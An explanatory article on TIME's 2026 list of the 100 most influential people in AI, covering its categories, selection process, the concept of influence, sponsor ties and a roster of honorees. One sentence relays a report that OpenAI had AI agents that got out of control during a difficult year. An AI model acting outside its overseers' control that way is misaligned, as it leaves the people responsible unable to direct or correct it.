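# TIME's 2026 list of the 100 most influential people in AI

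## What TIME published on August 27, 2026

The TIME100 AI is an annual list of the 100 people whom the American magazine TIME considers the most influential in artificial intelligence. TIME published the fourth edition on August 27, 2026. The magazine's editors sorted the honorees into four categories (Leaders, Innovators, Shapers and Thinkers), and its reporters wrote short profiles of them. The honorees include the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, as well as a US senator, the publisher of The New York Times and Paris Hilton.

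TIME wanted people who represented the main stories of the year and who, in its editors' judgment, were doing the most to drive them, according to a statement quoted in Benzinga's *Godfather Snubbed* (2026). Someone can represent a story without doing much to drive it. An actor, for example, may represent Hollywood's quarrel with AI well but have changed very little about how studios use it. A place on the list is therefore some evidence that a person has influence over AI, but the strength of that evidence probably varies a lot from name to name.

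### How the series began

The first list came out on September 7, 2023, about nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced much of the public to generative AI (software that produces text, images, video and other content). In *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI*, TIME's editor-in-chief, Sam Jacobs (2023), recalls the magazine's earlier coverage that year, which included a February cover on generative AI, a March essay by the AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky that came up in the White House briefing room, and a later cover about whether AI could mean the end of humanity. He called the first 100 honorees "a map of the relationships and power centers driving the development of AI".

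TIME's letter for the third edition, *How We Chose the TIME100 AI 2025* (2025), said more simply that the original purpose was to show that people, rather than machines, would determine where AI goes. The list is therefore limited to people, so a law, a chip shortage or a company's internal culture can appear only through somebody who represents it.

The 2026 cover shows well-known people. *《时代》杂志公布 2026 年全球 AI 百大人物榜* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews, mentions Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Eddie Wu of the Chinese company Alibaba, and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who now runs the startup World Labs. The 2025 cover was an abstract image, which the artist Refik Anadol's AI system produced from more than 5,000 old TIME covers that the magazine gave him (TIME, 2025).

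### Categories, entries and profiles

Most of the Leaders run large organizations. TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2026* (2026) opens the category with OpenAI executives Altman, Greg Brockman and Mark Chen. The category also includes Arvind Krishna of IBM. The Innovators mostly build products or techniques. They include Yang Zhilin of the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, Daniel Nadler of the medical AI company OpenEvidence, and the actor and filmmaker Ben Affleck.

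The Shapers include Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who heads the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, listed as co-founder of the Creators Coalition on AI. *Time назвал 100 самых влиятельных людей в сфере ИИ* (Вильтовский, 2026), a summary on the Russian site Lifehacker, also lists Senator Bernie Sanders among the Shapers. It lists the researcher Ilya Sutskever, the YouTuber Hank Green and the writer Andy Masley among the Thinkers. Each category holds about a quarter of the honorees.

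TIME does not define the four categories on the list page, and they overlap enough that a person's category tells readers rather little about how that person affects AI. Hock Tan of Broadcom, Andrew Feldman of Cerebras and Sanjay Mehrotra of Micron all run chip companies, yet Tan is a Leader and the other two are Innovators. Jack Clark of Anthropic is a Shaper, while his colleagues Dario and Daniela Amodei are Leaders. A.G. Sulzberger, publisher of The New York Times, is also a Leader, although his company builds no AI models and is suing OpenAI.

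TIME doesn't rank the honorees. It prints no numbers beside the names and places no category above another. But the order within a category isn't alphabetical, and some of the most famous names come first, so a reader could mistake the list for a ranking. Life.ru's *Альтман возглавил ТОП-100 самых влиятельных людей в сфере ИИ* (2026) treats it as one, with a headline that Altman "headed" the top 100. The entry he shares only came first among the Leaders.

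Benzinga made a different, more forgivable inference. Because Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, is missing from the 2026 list, Benzinga concluded that TIME was presenting Affleck, Gordon-Levitt, Hilton and Sanders as more influential in AI than he is. The title "The 100 Most Influential People in AI" does suggest that, but TIME's stated aim of identifying who is driving the year's storylines doesn't quite. Someone can matter a great deal to one storyline while mattering less than Huang to AI as a whole.

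There are 95 entries for the 100 people. Four of the entries are joint, and they account for the whole difference:

- Altman, Brockman and Chen of OpenAI
- Dario and Daniela Amodei, the siblings who co-founded Anthropic
- Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie, co-founders of Ricursive Intelligence
- Pat Grady and Alfred Lin, who lead the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital

OpenAI's leadership accounts for three honorees but only one entry, so a tally by company or country depends on whether it counts honorees or entries.

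Nearly every entry has a TIME reporter's byline, and the project credits name 17 reporters. The entry for the three OpenAI executives has no byline on the list page. TIME published a longer feature about them, "Inside OpenAI's Reboot" by Alex Heath, a day before the list.

The profiles contain reporting, some of it new. In one, according to a commentary on the list in The State of AI (2026), the researcher Yann LeCun describes a Sunday phone call in which Mark Zuckerberg tried to talk him out of leaving Meta. Another reports that Harvey, which sells AI to lawyers, was valued at more than $11 billion in March 2026 and counts more than 75 of the 100 highest-grossing American law firms as clients.

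The profiles also include unflattering details. A Chinese summary of the list, 凤凰网's *吴泳铭、李飞飞登《时代》百大AI人物封面，华为何庭波共11位华人上榜* (2026), relays TIME's account of a difficult period at OpenAI, with departing managers, AI agents that got out of control and a public backlash. Its summary of the Musk entry mentions that his AI lab came seventh out of nine developers in a recent safety ranking by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. TIME evidently doesn't intend a place on the list as approval of what the person has done, so the list is somewhat better evidence of influence than an award for merit would be.

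### The year behind the list

Jacobs described the AI landscape of 2026 as "explosive and divisive", according to The Express Tribune's *TIME names 100 most influential people in AI for 2026* (2026), a Reuters report. Musk merged his AI company xAI into his rocket company SpaceX and took the combined firm public in June, in what 凤凰网 calls the largest stock market listing in history. The Chinese developer Zhipu had listed its shares in January. Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over how the military could use its AI tools in war. Moonshot's models sometimes outperformed the best American ones. The State of AI reports that Jacobs wrote of a growing coalition of critics and named three honorees as part of it: Sanders, Gordon-Levitt, and Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of labor unions in the United States. Sanders told TIME, "I think we have to stop the development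 of superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people.

Much of the honorees' work involves building, selling, testing or opposing a few technologies. One is the frontier model, which is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. OpenAI and Anthropic both make frontier models and keep them on computers they control, so that customers pay for access.

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its developer has released its parameters, the numbers it acquired during training. The developer can't take the model back after release, and rivals can build on it. In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. That gap is part of the reason a list of influential people in AI now has to include people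 from well beyond a few American companies. Eddie Wu's entry, according to the Chinese summary, credits him with turning Alibaba into a world leader in open-source AI tools.

Compute means the chips and computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. It is one of the main causes of recent progress, along with better algorithms and larger datasets, and the amount available has grown exponentially since 2012, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The list therefore includes honorees who make no models but own data centers or manufacture chips, such as Larry Ellison of Oracle, whom Jacobs described as racing to build data centers.

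An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Companies, governments and independent groups run evaluations, for instance to find out whether a model could help someone break into computer systems. Two honorees lead organizations that run them. Arvind Raman is acting head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, and Beth Barnes founded the nonprofit evaluator METR.

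### TIME's other lists

TIME gives out several honors with similar names, and some people receive more than one. The oldest list is the TIME100, which covers every field from politics to sport. TIME published the 2026 edition, the 23rd, on April 15, as Arise TV's *Dangote, Pope Leo XIV, Trump, Xi Jinping Make TIME 100* (2026) reported. The TIME100 works differently from the AI list. Winston's *TIME reveals its 2026 100 most influential people* (2026) explains that TIME pairs each honoree with a guest contributor. Taylor Swift, for example, wrote about the actor Dakota Johnson, and Oprah Winfrey wrote about the designer Ralph Lauren. An admirer's tribute is weaker evidence than a reporter's profile.

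The overlap in names makes the two lists easy to confuse. The Amodei siblings were on the general list in April, according to The Daily Star's *Time 100 List*, and on the AI list in August. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and its parent company, was only on the April list. "Made the TIME100" could refer to either list, and journalists do confuse them. Benzinga, for example, writes that Musk "rejoined the Time 100 list" in 2025 in a passage about the AI list.

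Since 1927, TIME has named a Person of the Year, whoever its editors think most shaped the headlines of the previous twelve months. Catalini (2025), in *Time names ‘Architects of AI’ as its 2025 Person of the Year*, reported for the Associated Press that on December 11, 2025 TIME chose a group, the "Architects of AI", whom it described as the "individuals who imagined, designed, and built AI". One of the covers showed eight technology leaders on a steel beam, in imitation of a famous photograph of construction workers eating lunch above New York. Four of the eight (Musk, Altman, Dario Amodei and Li) appeared again on the cover of the AI list the following August. Two others, Huang and Zuckerberg, are not among the 100 honorees of 2026.

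TIME also publishes a TIME100 list of companies, whose sixth edition came out at the end of April (TIME, 2026), and the TIME100 Next, a list of emerging leaders in all fields. The latest TIME100 Next appeared on September 30, 2026, about a month after the AI list. In *Introducing the 2026 TIME100 Next*, Jacobs (2026) explains the list's purpose by saying that "influence can come early".

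## How TIME chose the names, and what influence means

### How the selection works

TIME's editors choose the list after months of research and with advice from people outside the magazine. Ayesha Javed, a senior editor, led the 2026 selection, according to a staff memo that TIME (2026) published four days after the list. She also led the 2024 edition with her colleague Emma Barker (TIME, 2024) and oversaw the 2025 edition, so three of the four lists partly reflect her judgment.

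Huawei (2026), in announcing that its chip executive He Tingbo had made the list, included what appears to be TIME's standard account of the process. Together with TIME's fuller description from 2023, it suggests roughly this sequence:

1. Editors and reporters review the main AI stories of the past year.
2. They ask experts and industry leaders for recommendations, and research the candidates.
3. The editors cut the candidates down to 100.
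4. Reporters write a profile for each entry.

TIME's account for 2026 includes no numbers. In 2023, Jacobs wrote that recommendations from dozens of sources had produced hundreds of nominations, so the editors must have turned down at least half. His staff interviewed nearly all of the final 100.

Honorees seem to learn the result before readers do. The State of AI (2026) reports that the robot maker AgiBot and the image library Shutterstock had published full press releases with executive quotes by lunchtime on publication day, and infers that the releases were written the week before.

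TIME doesn't explain in its announcements how the editors make the final cut. It gives no criteria for comparing, say, a chip executive with an actor, and it mentions no vote or scoring system. It doesn't name the experts who suggested candidates, or the people the editors considered and rejected. An outsider can't tell whether twenty experts suggested an honoree or an editor added the name to cover a story. The rejected names would probably be most useful to know, because readers could see whom the editors left out in favor of borderline choices.

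### What the list is for

Jacobs has described the list's purpose in several ways, not all of them about measuring influence. *How We Chose the 2026 TIME100 AI* (Jacobs, 2026), his latest letter, promises "the best new additions to our community of AI leaders" in the line under its headline. TIME used the same phrase in 2024, and said in that year's letter that it wanted to put people like Sundar Pichai of Google in dialogue with critics like Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, and to share their views with readers.

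New members benefit a community, but favoring new people can make a list a less accurate measure of influence. If the same 100 people had the most influence two years in a row, an accurate list would repeat all 100 names. Ninety-one of the 2024 honorees were new. TIME took this as a sign of how quickly the field was changing, but its editors had also sought out new people.

TIME has also changed its short description of the honorees, from people "who are building our AI future" in its 2024 and 2025 press releases to people "who have a stake in the future of AI" in the 2026 version, which Huawei reproduced. The new condition is much weaker, since an illustrator who loses work to image generators has a large stake in the future of AI and almost no influence over it. The change may just be a copywriter's attempt to include critics such as Bernie Sanders, who aren't building AI. But it fits a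 list that TIME compiles from the year's stories, because a story needs people who are affected as well as people who decide.

### A definition of influence

The word "influential" in the title needs a more exact meaning before anyone can check it. A reasonable one is the capacity to make an outcome in AI differ from what it would otherwise have been. The political scientist Robert Dahl defined power in much the same way in *The Concept of Power* (1957): A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. Dahl also proposed measuring it as a difference between two probabilities. Adapted to AI, that gives:

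influence over an outcome = P(outcome if the person acts) − P(outcome if the person does not act)

Suppose a bill on AI has a 40% chance of passing if a senator campaigns for it and a 30% chance if she doesn't. Her influence over that bill is ten percentage points. She might have no influence over which chips a data center uses. A claim that someone is influential in AI therefore needs to specify which outcome they influence, and compared with what.

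Only one of the two histories happens, so nobody can observe both probabilities. People usually look instead at what happened when the person was absent, what similar organizations did without them, or whether events changed course soon after they stepped in. All of these methods can mislead, but they are better than judging by job title.

The honorees of 2026 get their influence from at least five sources:

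- Deciding what is built. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Mark Chen can direct OpenAI's staff and computers toward one kind of model and away from another.
- Controlling inputs. Larry Ellison of Oracle and Hock Tan of Broadcom sell data center capacity and chips that AI developers need, and can affect who gets them, when and at what price.
- Measuring. Beth Barnes of METR and Arvind Raman of CAISI run tests of what models can do. Their results can change a decision about releasing a model, or a government's view of how urgent a risk is.
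- Bargaining or making law. Liz Shuler's federation can press employers and legislators over how companies use AI at work, and Sanders can introduce bills and vote on them.
- Commanding attention. Paris Hilton and the YouTuber Hank Green can get a large audience to think about something it would have ignored.

Many honorees draw on more than one of these sources of influence. Sanders has both a Senate vote and a very large following. His following probably matters more while his bills lack the votes to pass.

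Sources of influence differ in how many other people have to cooperate before anything changes. Altman can cancel a product more or less directly. An evaluator needs someone in authority to act on a test result. A celebrity needs an audience to listen, some of the audience to press their representatives, and the representatives to vote differently. If a celebrity's appeal has a one in ten chance of changing a senator's vote, and that vote has a one in ten chance of deciding the bill, the appeal raises the bill's chances by about one percentage point. That can still matter a lot when the bill is important, so needing many people to cooperate is a reason to ask for evidence about each step rather than a reason to dismiss someone.

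### Trying the definition on three cases

Liang Mong Song is co-chief executive of SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. The State of AI attributes his place on the list to his power to put "a hard ceiling" on Chinese chip production. That power would make him one of the most influential people on the list, since Chinese developers who can't buy the best foreign chips depend on what Chinese factories can make.

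The claim is probably too strong. Export controls on chipmaking machines also limit what SMIC can produce, and Liang can't change those. He also shares the post of co-chief executive with Zhao Haijun. *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026), an article from the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes Zhao on the company's results. Those results were very strong, with quarterly revenue above $3 billion, but they are weak evidence of Liang's influence. Hua Hong, a Chinese chipmaker where Liang doesn't work, increased its profit by even more in the same quarter (386%), and both companies credited demand for AI.

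His personal influence is more likely to lie in manufacturing technique. Before joining SMIC, he worked at TSMC and Samsung, two of the few companies that make the most advanced chips, and engineers with that experience are hard to replace. If SMIC mastered a generation of chips two years earlier because of him, then every Chinese developer that used those chips got them two years sooner. So he passes the test, but he mainly affects how soon China can make certain chips, while the ceiling itself depends on many other people.

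Whether Paris Hilton counts as influential depends on the outcome being considered. She has almost no influence over what OpenAI trains next, but her fame might plausibly matter to her campaign for a federal law against sexually explicit deepfakes. If most legislators already supported the law, her campaign changed little, however many people saw it. But if the bill was stuck because nobody in Congress thought it urgent, a famous victim of non-consensual imagery could have made a real difference. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang and Lisa Su snubbed by TIME’s 2026 list* (2026) objects to her inclusion when the heads of Nvidia and AMD are missing, but she may well have more influence over this one law than either of them.

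Putting Liang and Hilton "in the same hundred under one heading", as The State of AI complains, hides this difference.

Chief executives are a harder case than either. A chief executive might approve a $10 billion data center because customers are demanding capacity, the board wants growth and every competitor is building. If she left, her successor would face the same pressures and would probably approve it too. If the project had a 95% chance of going ahead under her and a 93% chance under her likely successor, her own influence over it would be two percentage points, despite the enormous power of her office.

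One could reply that she could still cancel it, and that her signature matters while she holds the job because the definition is about capacity. That is fair, but the result depends on the comparison. Her influence looks large if we compare signing with refusing to sign, but small if we compare her with the person who would replace her. It also looks small if the board would dismiss her for refusing and then build anyway. The comparison with a replacement seems more useful for judging whether a list of people explains where AI is going, because TIME's premise is that these individuals matter, not merely the positions they hold.

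When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, it created a rare test of his personal influence. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. This is decent evidence that his influence was personal, since the employees did not believe that any competent successor would do. But it reflects only how the staff saw him, and they also had money at stake in a planned share sale.

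### From the list to influence

Few readers will run this test on 100 people. They'll trust the list, and their reasoning, spelled out, goes something like this:

1. Informed people know who is influential in AI.
2. When TIME asks, they name those people.
3. TIME's editors keep the names with the best support.
4. So the people on the list are influential.

Sociologists and political scientists debated very similar reasoning in the 1950s and 1960s. The debate began with Floyd Hunter's *Community Power Structure* (1953), a study of who ran Atlanta. Hunter collected lists of prominent people in business, government, civic associations and society life, then had a panel of 14 local judges pick the most influential, which left him with 40 names. He interviewed 27 of the 40 and asked them, among other things, which of the others they would choose to lead a major project. He concluded that a small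 group, mostly businessmen, set policy for the city and that elected officials largely carried it out. Identifying powerful people by asking informed people to name them became known as the reputational method.

TIME's procedure is a looser version of Hunter's. Both TIME and Hunter started with a pool of candidates and asked knowledgeable people to help narrow it. But Hunter reported how many choices each leader received, so a critic could check his conclusions against his data. TIME's editors are free to ignore the recommendations, and readers can't see when they do.

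#### Whether informed people know

Raymond Wolfinger attacked the method in *Reputation and Reality in the Study of "Community Power"* (1960). He objected mainly that Hunter had collected opinions about power, which a researcher still has to check against events. People confuse power with social standing. They may also mean different things by "power", so two informants who name the same banker might be making different claims about him.

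Nelson Polsby, in *How to Study Community Power* (1960), added that asking "Who runs this city?" assumes that somebody does. A panel required to name 40 people will do so whether the city has five powerful people or five hundred. The same problem applies to TIME's AI list, which has named exactly 100 people every year. Nothing about the field makes 100 the right number, and only an editor's preference may separate the hundredth honoree from the person in 101st place.

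Dahl studied decisions instead. In *Who Governs?* (1961), he traced who had started, changed or blocked proposals on urban redevelopment, public schools and party nominations in New Haven, Connecticut. Mostly different people were influential in each area, with the mayor as the main exception. If AI resembles New Haven, a general reputation for influence hides what a person is influential over, which is the most important fact about them.

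This may damage TIME's premise less than it damaged Hunter's, at least for some honorees. People who work at AI companies usually know who makes the decisions there, and a chip buyer knows which supplier can hold up an order. They know less about areas further from their own work. A machine learning researcher asked about labor unions or Chinese chip factories may be repeating what they read in the news, in which case TIME is collecting journalists' opinions secondhand. TIME consults dozens of people, which helps if they come from many fields, but it doesn't identify them, so it's hard to tell whether they do.

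#### Whether they name the people they know to be influential

Someone who knows who is influential may still recommend somebody else. Recommending a colleague, an investor or an ally to TIME does them a favor, and the person who does it gives up nothing. In 2024, TIME consulted the previous year's honorees, who could recommend people from their own circles. The State of AI objects that by using recommendations from established people, TIME is partly measuring whom the field would like to see recognized.

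The same commentary argues that the method lags, because prominent people name people they have already noticed, and they notice them well after the work is done. The process may therefore miss whoever will matter most in 2027. This seems right about researchers and founders, but less so about people whose influence comes with an office. Someone who takes over a government testing body, for example, becomes influential and visible at about the same time.

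TIME's preference for new names counteracts some of this. If an established circle could recommend only its own members, the list would repeat far more names than it does. Reporters who cover AI can also overrule a self-serving suggestion, and they have good reason to, because a weak choice embarrasses the magazine.

#### Whether the editors keep the best supported names

This is the weakest premise, because TIME doesn't claim it. The editors want people who represent the year's stories, new additions, and evidently a mix of occupations and countries. These aims are sensible for a magazine, but each gives the editors a reason to choose a less influential person over a more influential one. If the experts had recommended eight chip executives ahead of any actor, the editors might well have kept four of them and added an actor.

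*Two Faces of Power* (1962), by Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, describes a further problem with starting from stories. They accepted some of the criticism of Hunter but thought Dahl's method had its own gap, because a person can also exercise power by keeping an issue from coming up for decision. One of their examples is a professor who complains about a policy in his office and then stays silent at the faculty meeting, perhaps because he expects to lose or to look disloyal. A researcher who studies only the meeting's votes will find no conflict or exercise of power.

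AI offers many opportunities for this kind of influence. A lobbyist may persuade a committee chair not to schedule a hearing, or a manager may quietly drop a safety study before anyone outside the company has heard of it. Journalists seldom write about things that didn't happen, so a list that begins with the year's main stories will tend to miss these people. Asking insiders helps, since a colleague may know who blocked a proposal even when no public record exists. Bachrach and Baratz's argument therefore counts against the editors' starting point more than against asking for names.

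Robert Presthus later applied both methods to two small towns in New York State in *Men at the Top* (1964). He concluded that they complemented each other, since each picked up people the other missed. On that view, a person's reputation is a good reason to examine their decisions but can't adequately replace that examination. TIME's profiles can therefore be more informative than the list, because when a reporter describes a specific choice an honoree made, readers can ask what would have happened otherwise.

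### Sponsors and the dinner

The editors may also have commercial reasons to prefer some names. TIME earns money from events, and each recent AI list has come with a sponsored dinner in San Francisco. TIME (2024) announced that year's dinner in the same press release as the list, and did so again in 2025. For 2026, The State of AI names Deloitte, Booking.com and Cognizant as the sponsors.

Cognizant, an American technology services company, has been a sponsor in all three years. Its chief executive, Ravi Kumar S, has been an honoree in two of them.

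| Dinner | Premier partner | Signature partners | Kumar on that year's list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 16, 2024 | Cognizant | Northern Data Group | No |
| October 13, 2025 | PepsiCo | Cognizant, General Catalyst, Qualcomm Technologies | Yes |
| September 14, 2026 | Deloitte | Booking.com, Cognizant | Yes |

Cognizant (2025) announced Kumar's first listing in August 2025. It announced his second a year later in *Ravi Kumar S Recognized on TIME100 AI List* (2026), which quoted the company's chair as saying that the honor reflected Cognizant's emergence as one of the leading "AI builders". The 2026 release didn't mention that Cognizant was also a sponsor.

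It is slightly unclear whether the companies sponsor the dinner or the list. In 2024 and 2025 TIME described them as presenting the dinner, but The State of AI calls Deloitte the premier sponsor of the 2026 list. The distinction matters less than it might seem, since many of the dinner's guests and speakers come from the list.

Sponsors do get time on stage. Dodds (2026) covered a panel at the 2026 dinner for TIME in *Panelists Discuss AI’s Potential Impacts, for Better or Worse, on the Economy*. The panelists were Doreen Bogdan-Martin of the International Telecommunication Union and the heads of two companies that sponsored the event, Kumar and Glenn Fogel of Booking Holdings (which owns Booking.com).

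No evidence has emerged that sponsors choose honorees. The State of AI, which is otherwise quite critical of the arrangement, reports seeing nothing to suggest it. Cognizant had the top sponsorship tier at the 2024 dinner, but Kumar wasn't on that year's list, and he joined it in a year when the company had a lower tier. That is mild evidence against a simple purchase of a place on the list. But a relationship that developed over time, or coincidence, could produce the same pattern, so the three years don't show much either way.

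Kumar also has some claim to a place on the list in his own right. In TIME's *Ravi Kumar S* (2026), Aimee Groth reports that Cognizant employs roughly 356,000 people and is rolling out about 8,000 AI projects for its clients. Somebody who directs that work affects how many ordinary companies use AI. But Groth gives most of the profile to his opinion that governments should tax capital more heavily relative to payroll, so that companies keep more workers. Kumar cannot enact that policy, and Groth describes no government that has adopted it because of him. On the counterfactual test, the profile is better evidence that anyone in Kumar's job would be influential than that Kumar himself is.

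A subtler worry is that TIME benefits from naming people whom sponsors and ticket buyers would like to meet. TIME told its staff in the August memo that it had held AI events in Davos, Cannes, New York and San Francisco during 2026, would start a TIME100 AI Leadership Forum in Washington in 2027, and was exploring more gatherings abroad. It also lists dinners for leaders in art and for technology and data executives within a month of its AI dinner. Even if no sponsor asks for anything, an editor who knows about these events might, without noticing, favor someone who speaks well on a panel over an obscure engineer who matters more but hates publicity.

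But the events business may help pay for the reporting that makes the profiles worth reading. The same memo announced two new senior correspondents, a third journalist's move to San Francisco, and a plan to publish TIME's AI newsletter five days a week.

TIME has business ties to the field beyond its sponsors. Its owners, Marc and Lynne Benioff, have invested in AI startups, and so has Salesforce, the software company Marc Benioff runs. The 2024 honorees included Salesforce's chief scientist, Silvio Savarese. After that year's dinner, TIME moderated a series of talks with honorees at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference, where staff handed out a special edition of the AI issue. TIME also acknowledged in its 2024 letter that media companies, itself included, were forming partnerships with leading AI companies.

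In 2023, Jacobs told readers about the owners' investments and said that TIME had disclosed them where they were relevant. Groth's profile of Kumar has no such note about Cognizant's sponsorship. A one-sentence note would have been enough to let readers decide how much the connection matters.

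## The honorees by category, occupation and country

TIME's editors have a lot of freedom in choosing the list, so the makeup of the final hundred partly reflects their preferences. Of TIME's 95 entries, OpenAI's covers three people and the other three joint entries cover two each. The total is 100 if the remaining 91 cover one person each:

91 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 100

凤凰网 gives the number of people in each category, so that assumption can be checked. The Leaders and Innovators fill 47 entries, which leaves 48 for the 49 Shapers and Thinkers, because Grady and Lin share an entry.

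| Category | Entries | Honorees |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | 23 | 26 |
| Innovators | 24 | 25 |
| Shapers | 24 | 25 |
| Thinkers | 24 | 24 |
| Total | 95 | 100 |

### The roster

The tables below list 73 of the 100 honorees. They include every Leader and Innovator but only 22 of the 49 Shapers and Thinkers, because the other 27 names are unconfirmed.

Many honorees have several jobs, and some work in one country for an organization in another. Two rules settle most of these cases:

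- Occupation follows the post that TIME prints, where it is known, and otherwise the person's main post. A "company head" is a founder, chief executive, president or chair of a company, including a subsidiary.
- Country means the country where the person's organization has its headquarters. For people without an organization, it is where they mainly work.

#### Leaders

| Honoree | Post | Occupation | Country |
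|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | CEO, OpenAI | Company head | US |
| Greg Brockman | President, OpenAI | Company head | US |
| Mark Chen | Chief research officer, OpenAI | Company staff | US |
| Elon Musk | CEO, SpaceX | Company head | US |
| Dario Amodei | Co-founder, Anthropic | Company head | US |
| Daniela Amodei | Co-founder, Anthropic | Company head | US |
| Arvind Krishna | CEO and chairman, IBM | Company head | US |
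| Lila Ibrahim | Chief AI readiness officer, Google DeepMind | Company staff | UK |
| Liang Rubo | Co-founder, chairman and CEO, ByteDance | Company head | China |
| A.G. Sulzberger | Publisher and chairman, The New York Times Co. | Company head | US |
| Hock Tan | CEO, Broadcom (chips) | Company head | US |
| Arvind Raman | Acting head, CAISI; director of its parent agency, NIST | Official | US |
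| Jeff Bezos | Founder, Amazon; co-CEO, Prometheus | Company head | US |
| Moustapha Cissé | Founder and CEO, Kera Health Platforms | Company head | Senegal |
| Josh Payne | Founder and CEO, Nscale (data centers) | Company head | UK |
| Larry Ellison | Co-founder, CTO and executive chairman, Oracle | Company head | US |
| He Tingbo | Director, Huawei | Company staff | China |
| Valerii Borovyk | Founder and CEO, First Contact (drones) | Company head | Ukraine |
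| Joëlle Pineau | Chief AI officer, Cohere (AI models) | Company staff | Canada |
| Matt Garman | CEO, Amazon Web Services | Company head | US |
| Ali Ghodsi | Co-founder and CEO, Databricks (data software) | Company head | US |
| Eddie Wu | CEO, Alibaba | Company head | China |
| Elizabeth Reid | Head of Search, Google | Company staff | US |
| Nigel Vaz | CEO, Publicis Sapient (consulting) | Company head | US |
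| Michael Intrator | Co-founder and CEO, CoreWeave (data centers) | Company head | US |
| Liang Mong Song | Co-CEO, SMIC (chips) | Company head | China |

#### Innovators

| Honoree | Post | Occupation | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Nadler | Founder and CEO, OpenEvidence (medical AI) | Company head | US |
| Ben Affleck | Actor and filmmaker | Artist or media figure | US |
| Stella Li | Executive vice president, BYD (electric cars) | Company staff | China |
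| Michael Truell | Co-founder and CEO, Cursor (coding tools) | Company head | US |
| Azalia Mirhoseini | Co-founder, Ricursive Intelligence (chip design) | Company head | US |
| Anna Goldie | Co-founder, Ricursive Intelligence | Company head | US |
| Yang Zhilin | Co-founder and CEO, Moonshot AI | Company head | China |
| Peter Steinberger | Creator, OpenClaw (open-source AI agent) | Other nonprofit | Unclear |
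| Anima Anandkumar | Professor, Caltech | Academic | US |
| Mohamed Moussa | Co-founder and CTO, Tarteel (Quran recitation app) | Company head | US |
| Coerte Voorhees | Writer and filmmaker | Artist or media figure | US |
| Brendan Foody | Co-founder and CEO, Mercor (recruits experts to train AI) | Company head | US |
| Mikey Shulman | Co-founder and CEO, Suno (AI music) | Company head | US |
| Danielle Boyer | Founder, The STEAM Connection (robotics education) | Other nonprofit | US |
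| Utkarsh Saxena | Co-founder and CEO, Adalat AI (tools for courts) | Other nonprofit | India |
| Uljan Sharka | Founder and CEO, Domyn (AI models) | Company head | Italy |
| Andrew Feldman | Co-founder and CEO, Cerebras Systems (chips) | Company head | US |
| Deng Taihua | Co-founder, chairman and CEO, AgiBot (robots) | Company head | China |
| Zhang Peng | CEO, Zhipu (AI models) | Company head | China |
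| Winston Weinberg | Co-founder and CEO, Harvey (legal AI) | Company head | US |
| Suchi Saria | Founder and CEO, Bayesian Health | Company head | US |
| Sanjay Mehrotra | Chairman, president and CEO, Micron (memory chips) | Company head | US |
| Vivek Raghavan | Co-founder, Sarvam AI (AI models) | Company head | India |
| Hon Weng Chong | Founder and CEO, Cortical Labs (computing with living neurons) | Company head | Australia |
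| Xiao Hong | Founder and CEO, Manus (AI agents) | Company head | Singapore |

#### Shapers and Thinkers

Reports on the list give a category for 11 of these 22 people. The other 11 aren't among the Leaders or Innovators, so each must be a Shaper or a Thinker. They include Bernadette Meehan, Sanmi Koyejo, Max Tegmark and Mira Murati (TIME profiles, 2026).

| Honoree | Post | Category | Occupation | Country |
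|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doreen Bogdan-Martin | Secretary-general, International Telecommunication Union | Shaper | Official | Switzerland |
| Joseph Gordon-Levitt | Co-founder, Creators Coalition on AI | Shaper | Campaigner | US |
| Pat Grady | Co-steward, Sequoia Capital | Shaper | Investor | US |
| Alfred Lin | Co-steward, Sequoia Capital | Shaper | Investor | US |
| Paris Hilton | Media personality | Shaper | Artist or media figure | US |
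| Bernie Sanders | US senator | Shaper | Official | US |
| Jack Clark | Co-founder, Anthropic | Shaper | Company head | US |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder, Safe Superintelligence | Thinker | Company head | US |
| Hank Green | YouTuber | Thinker | Artist or media figure | US |
| Andy Masley | Writer | Thinker | Artist or media figure | US |
| Josh Parker | Head of sustainability, Nvidia | Thinker | Company staff | US |
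| Beth Barnes | Founder, METR | Unconfirmed | Other nonprofit | US |
| Sanmi Koyejo | Computer scientist, Stanford | Unconfirmed | Academic | US |
| Ravi Kumar S | CEO, Cognizant | Unconfirmed | Company head | US |
| Yann LeCun | Co-founder and executive chair, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs | Unconfirmed | Company head | France |
| Fei-Fei Li | Co-founder and CEO, World Labs | Unconfirmed | Company head | US |
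| Bernadette Meehan | CEO, Wikimedia Foundation (runs Wikipedia) | Unconfirmed | Other nonprofit | US |
| Mira Murati | Co-founder and CEO, Thinking Machines Lab | Unconfirmed | Company head | US |
| Alessandra Sala | Senior director of AI and data science, Shutterstock | Unconfirmed | Company staff | US |
| Liz Shuler | President, AFL-CIO | Unconfirmed | Campaigner | US |
| Max Tegmark | President, Future of Life Institute | Unconfirmed | Campaigner | US |
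| Zhou Bowen | Director and chief scientist, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Unconfirmed | Academic | China |

### Occupations

The Express Tribune describes the list as a mix of executives, researchers, entrepreneurs, policymakers, labor advocates and people from the creative industries. All are represented, but executives and entrepreneurs greatly outnumber the rest.

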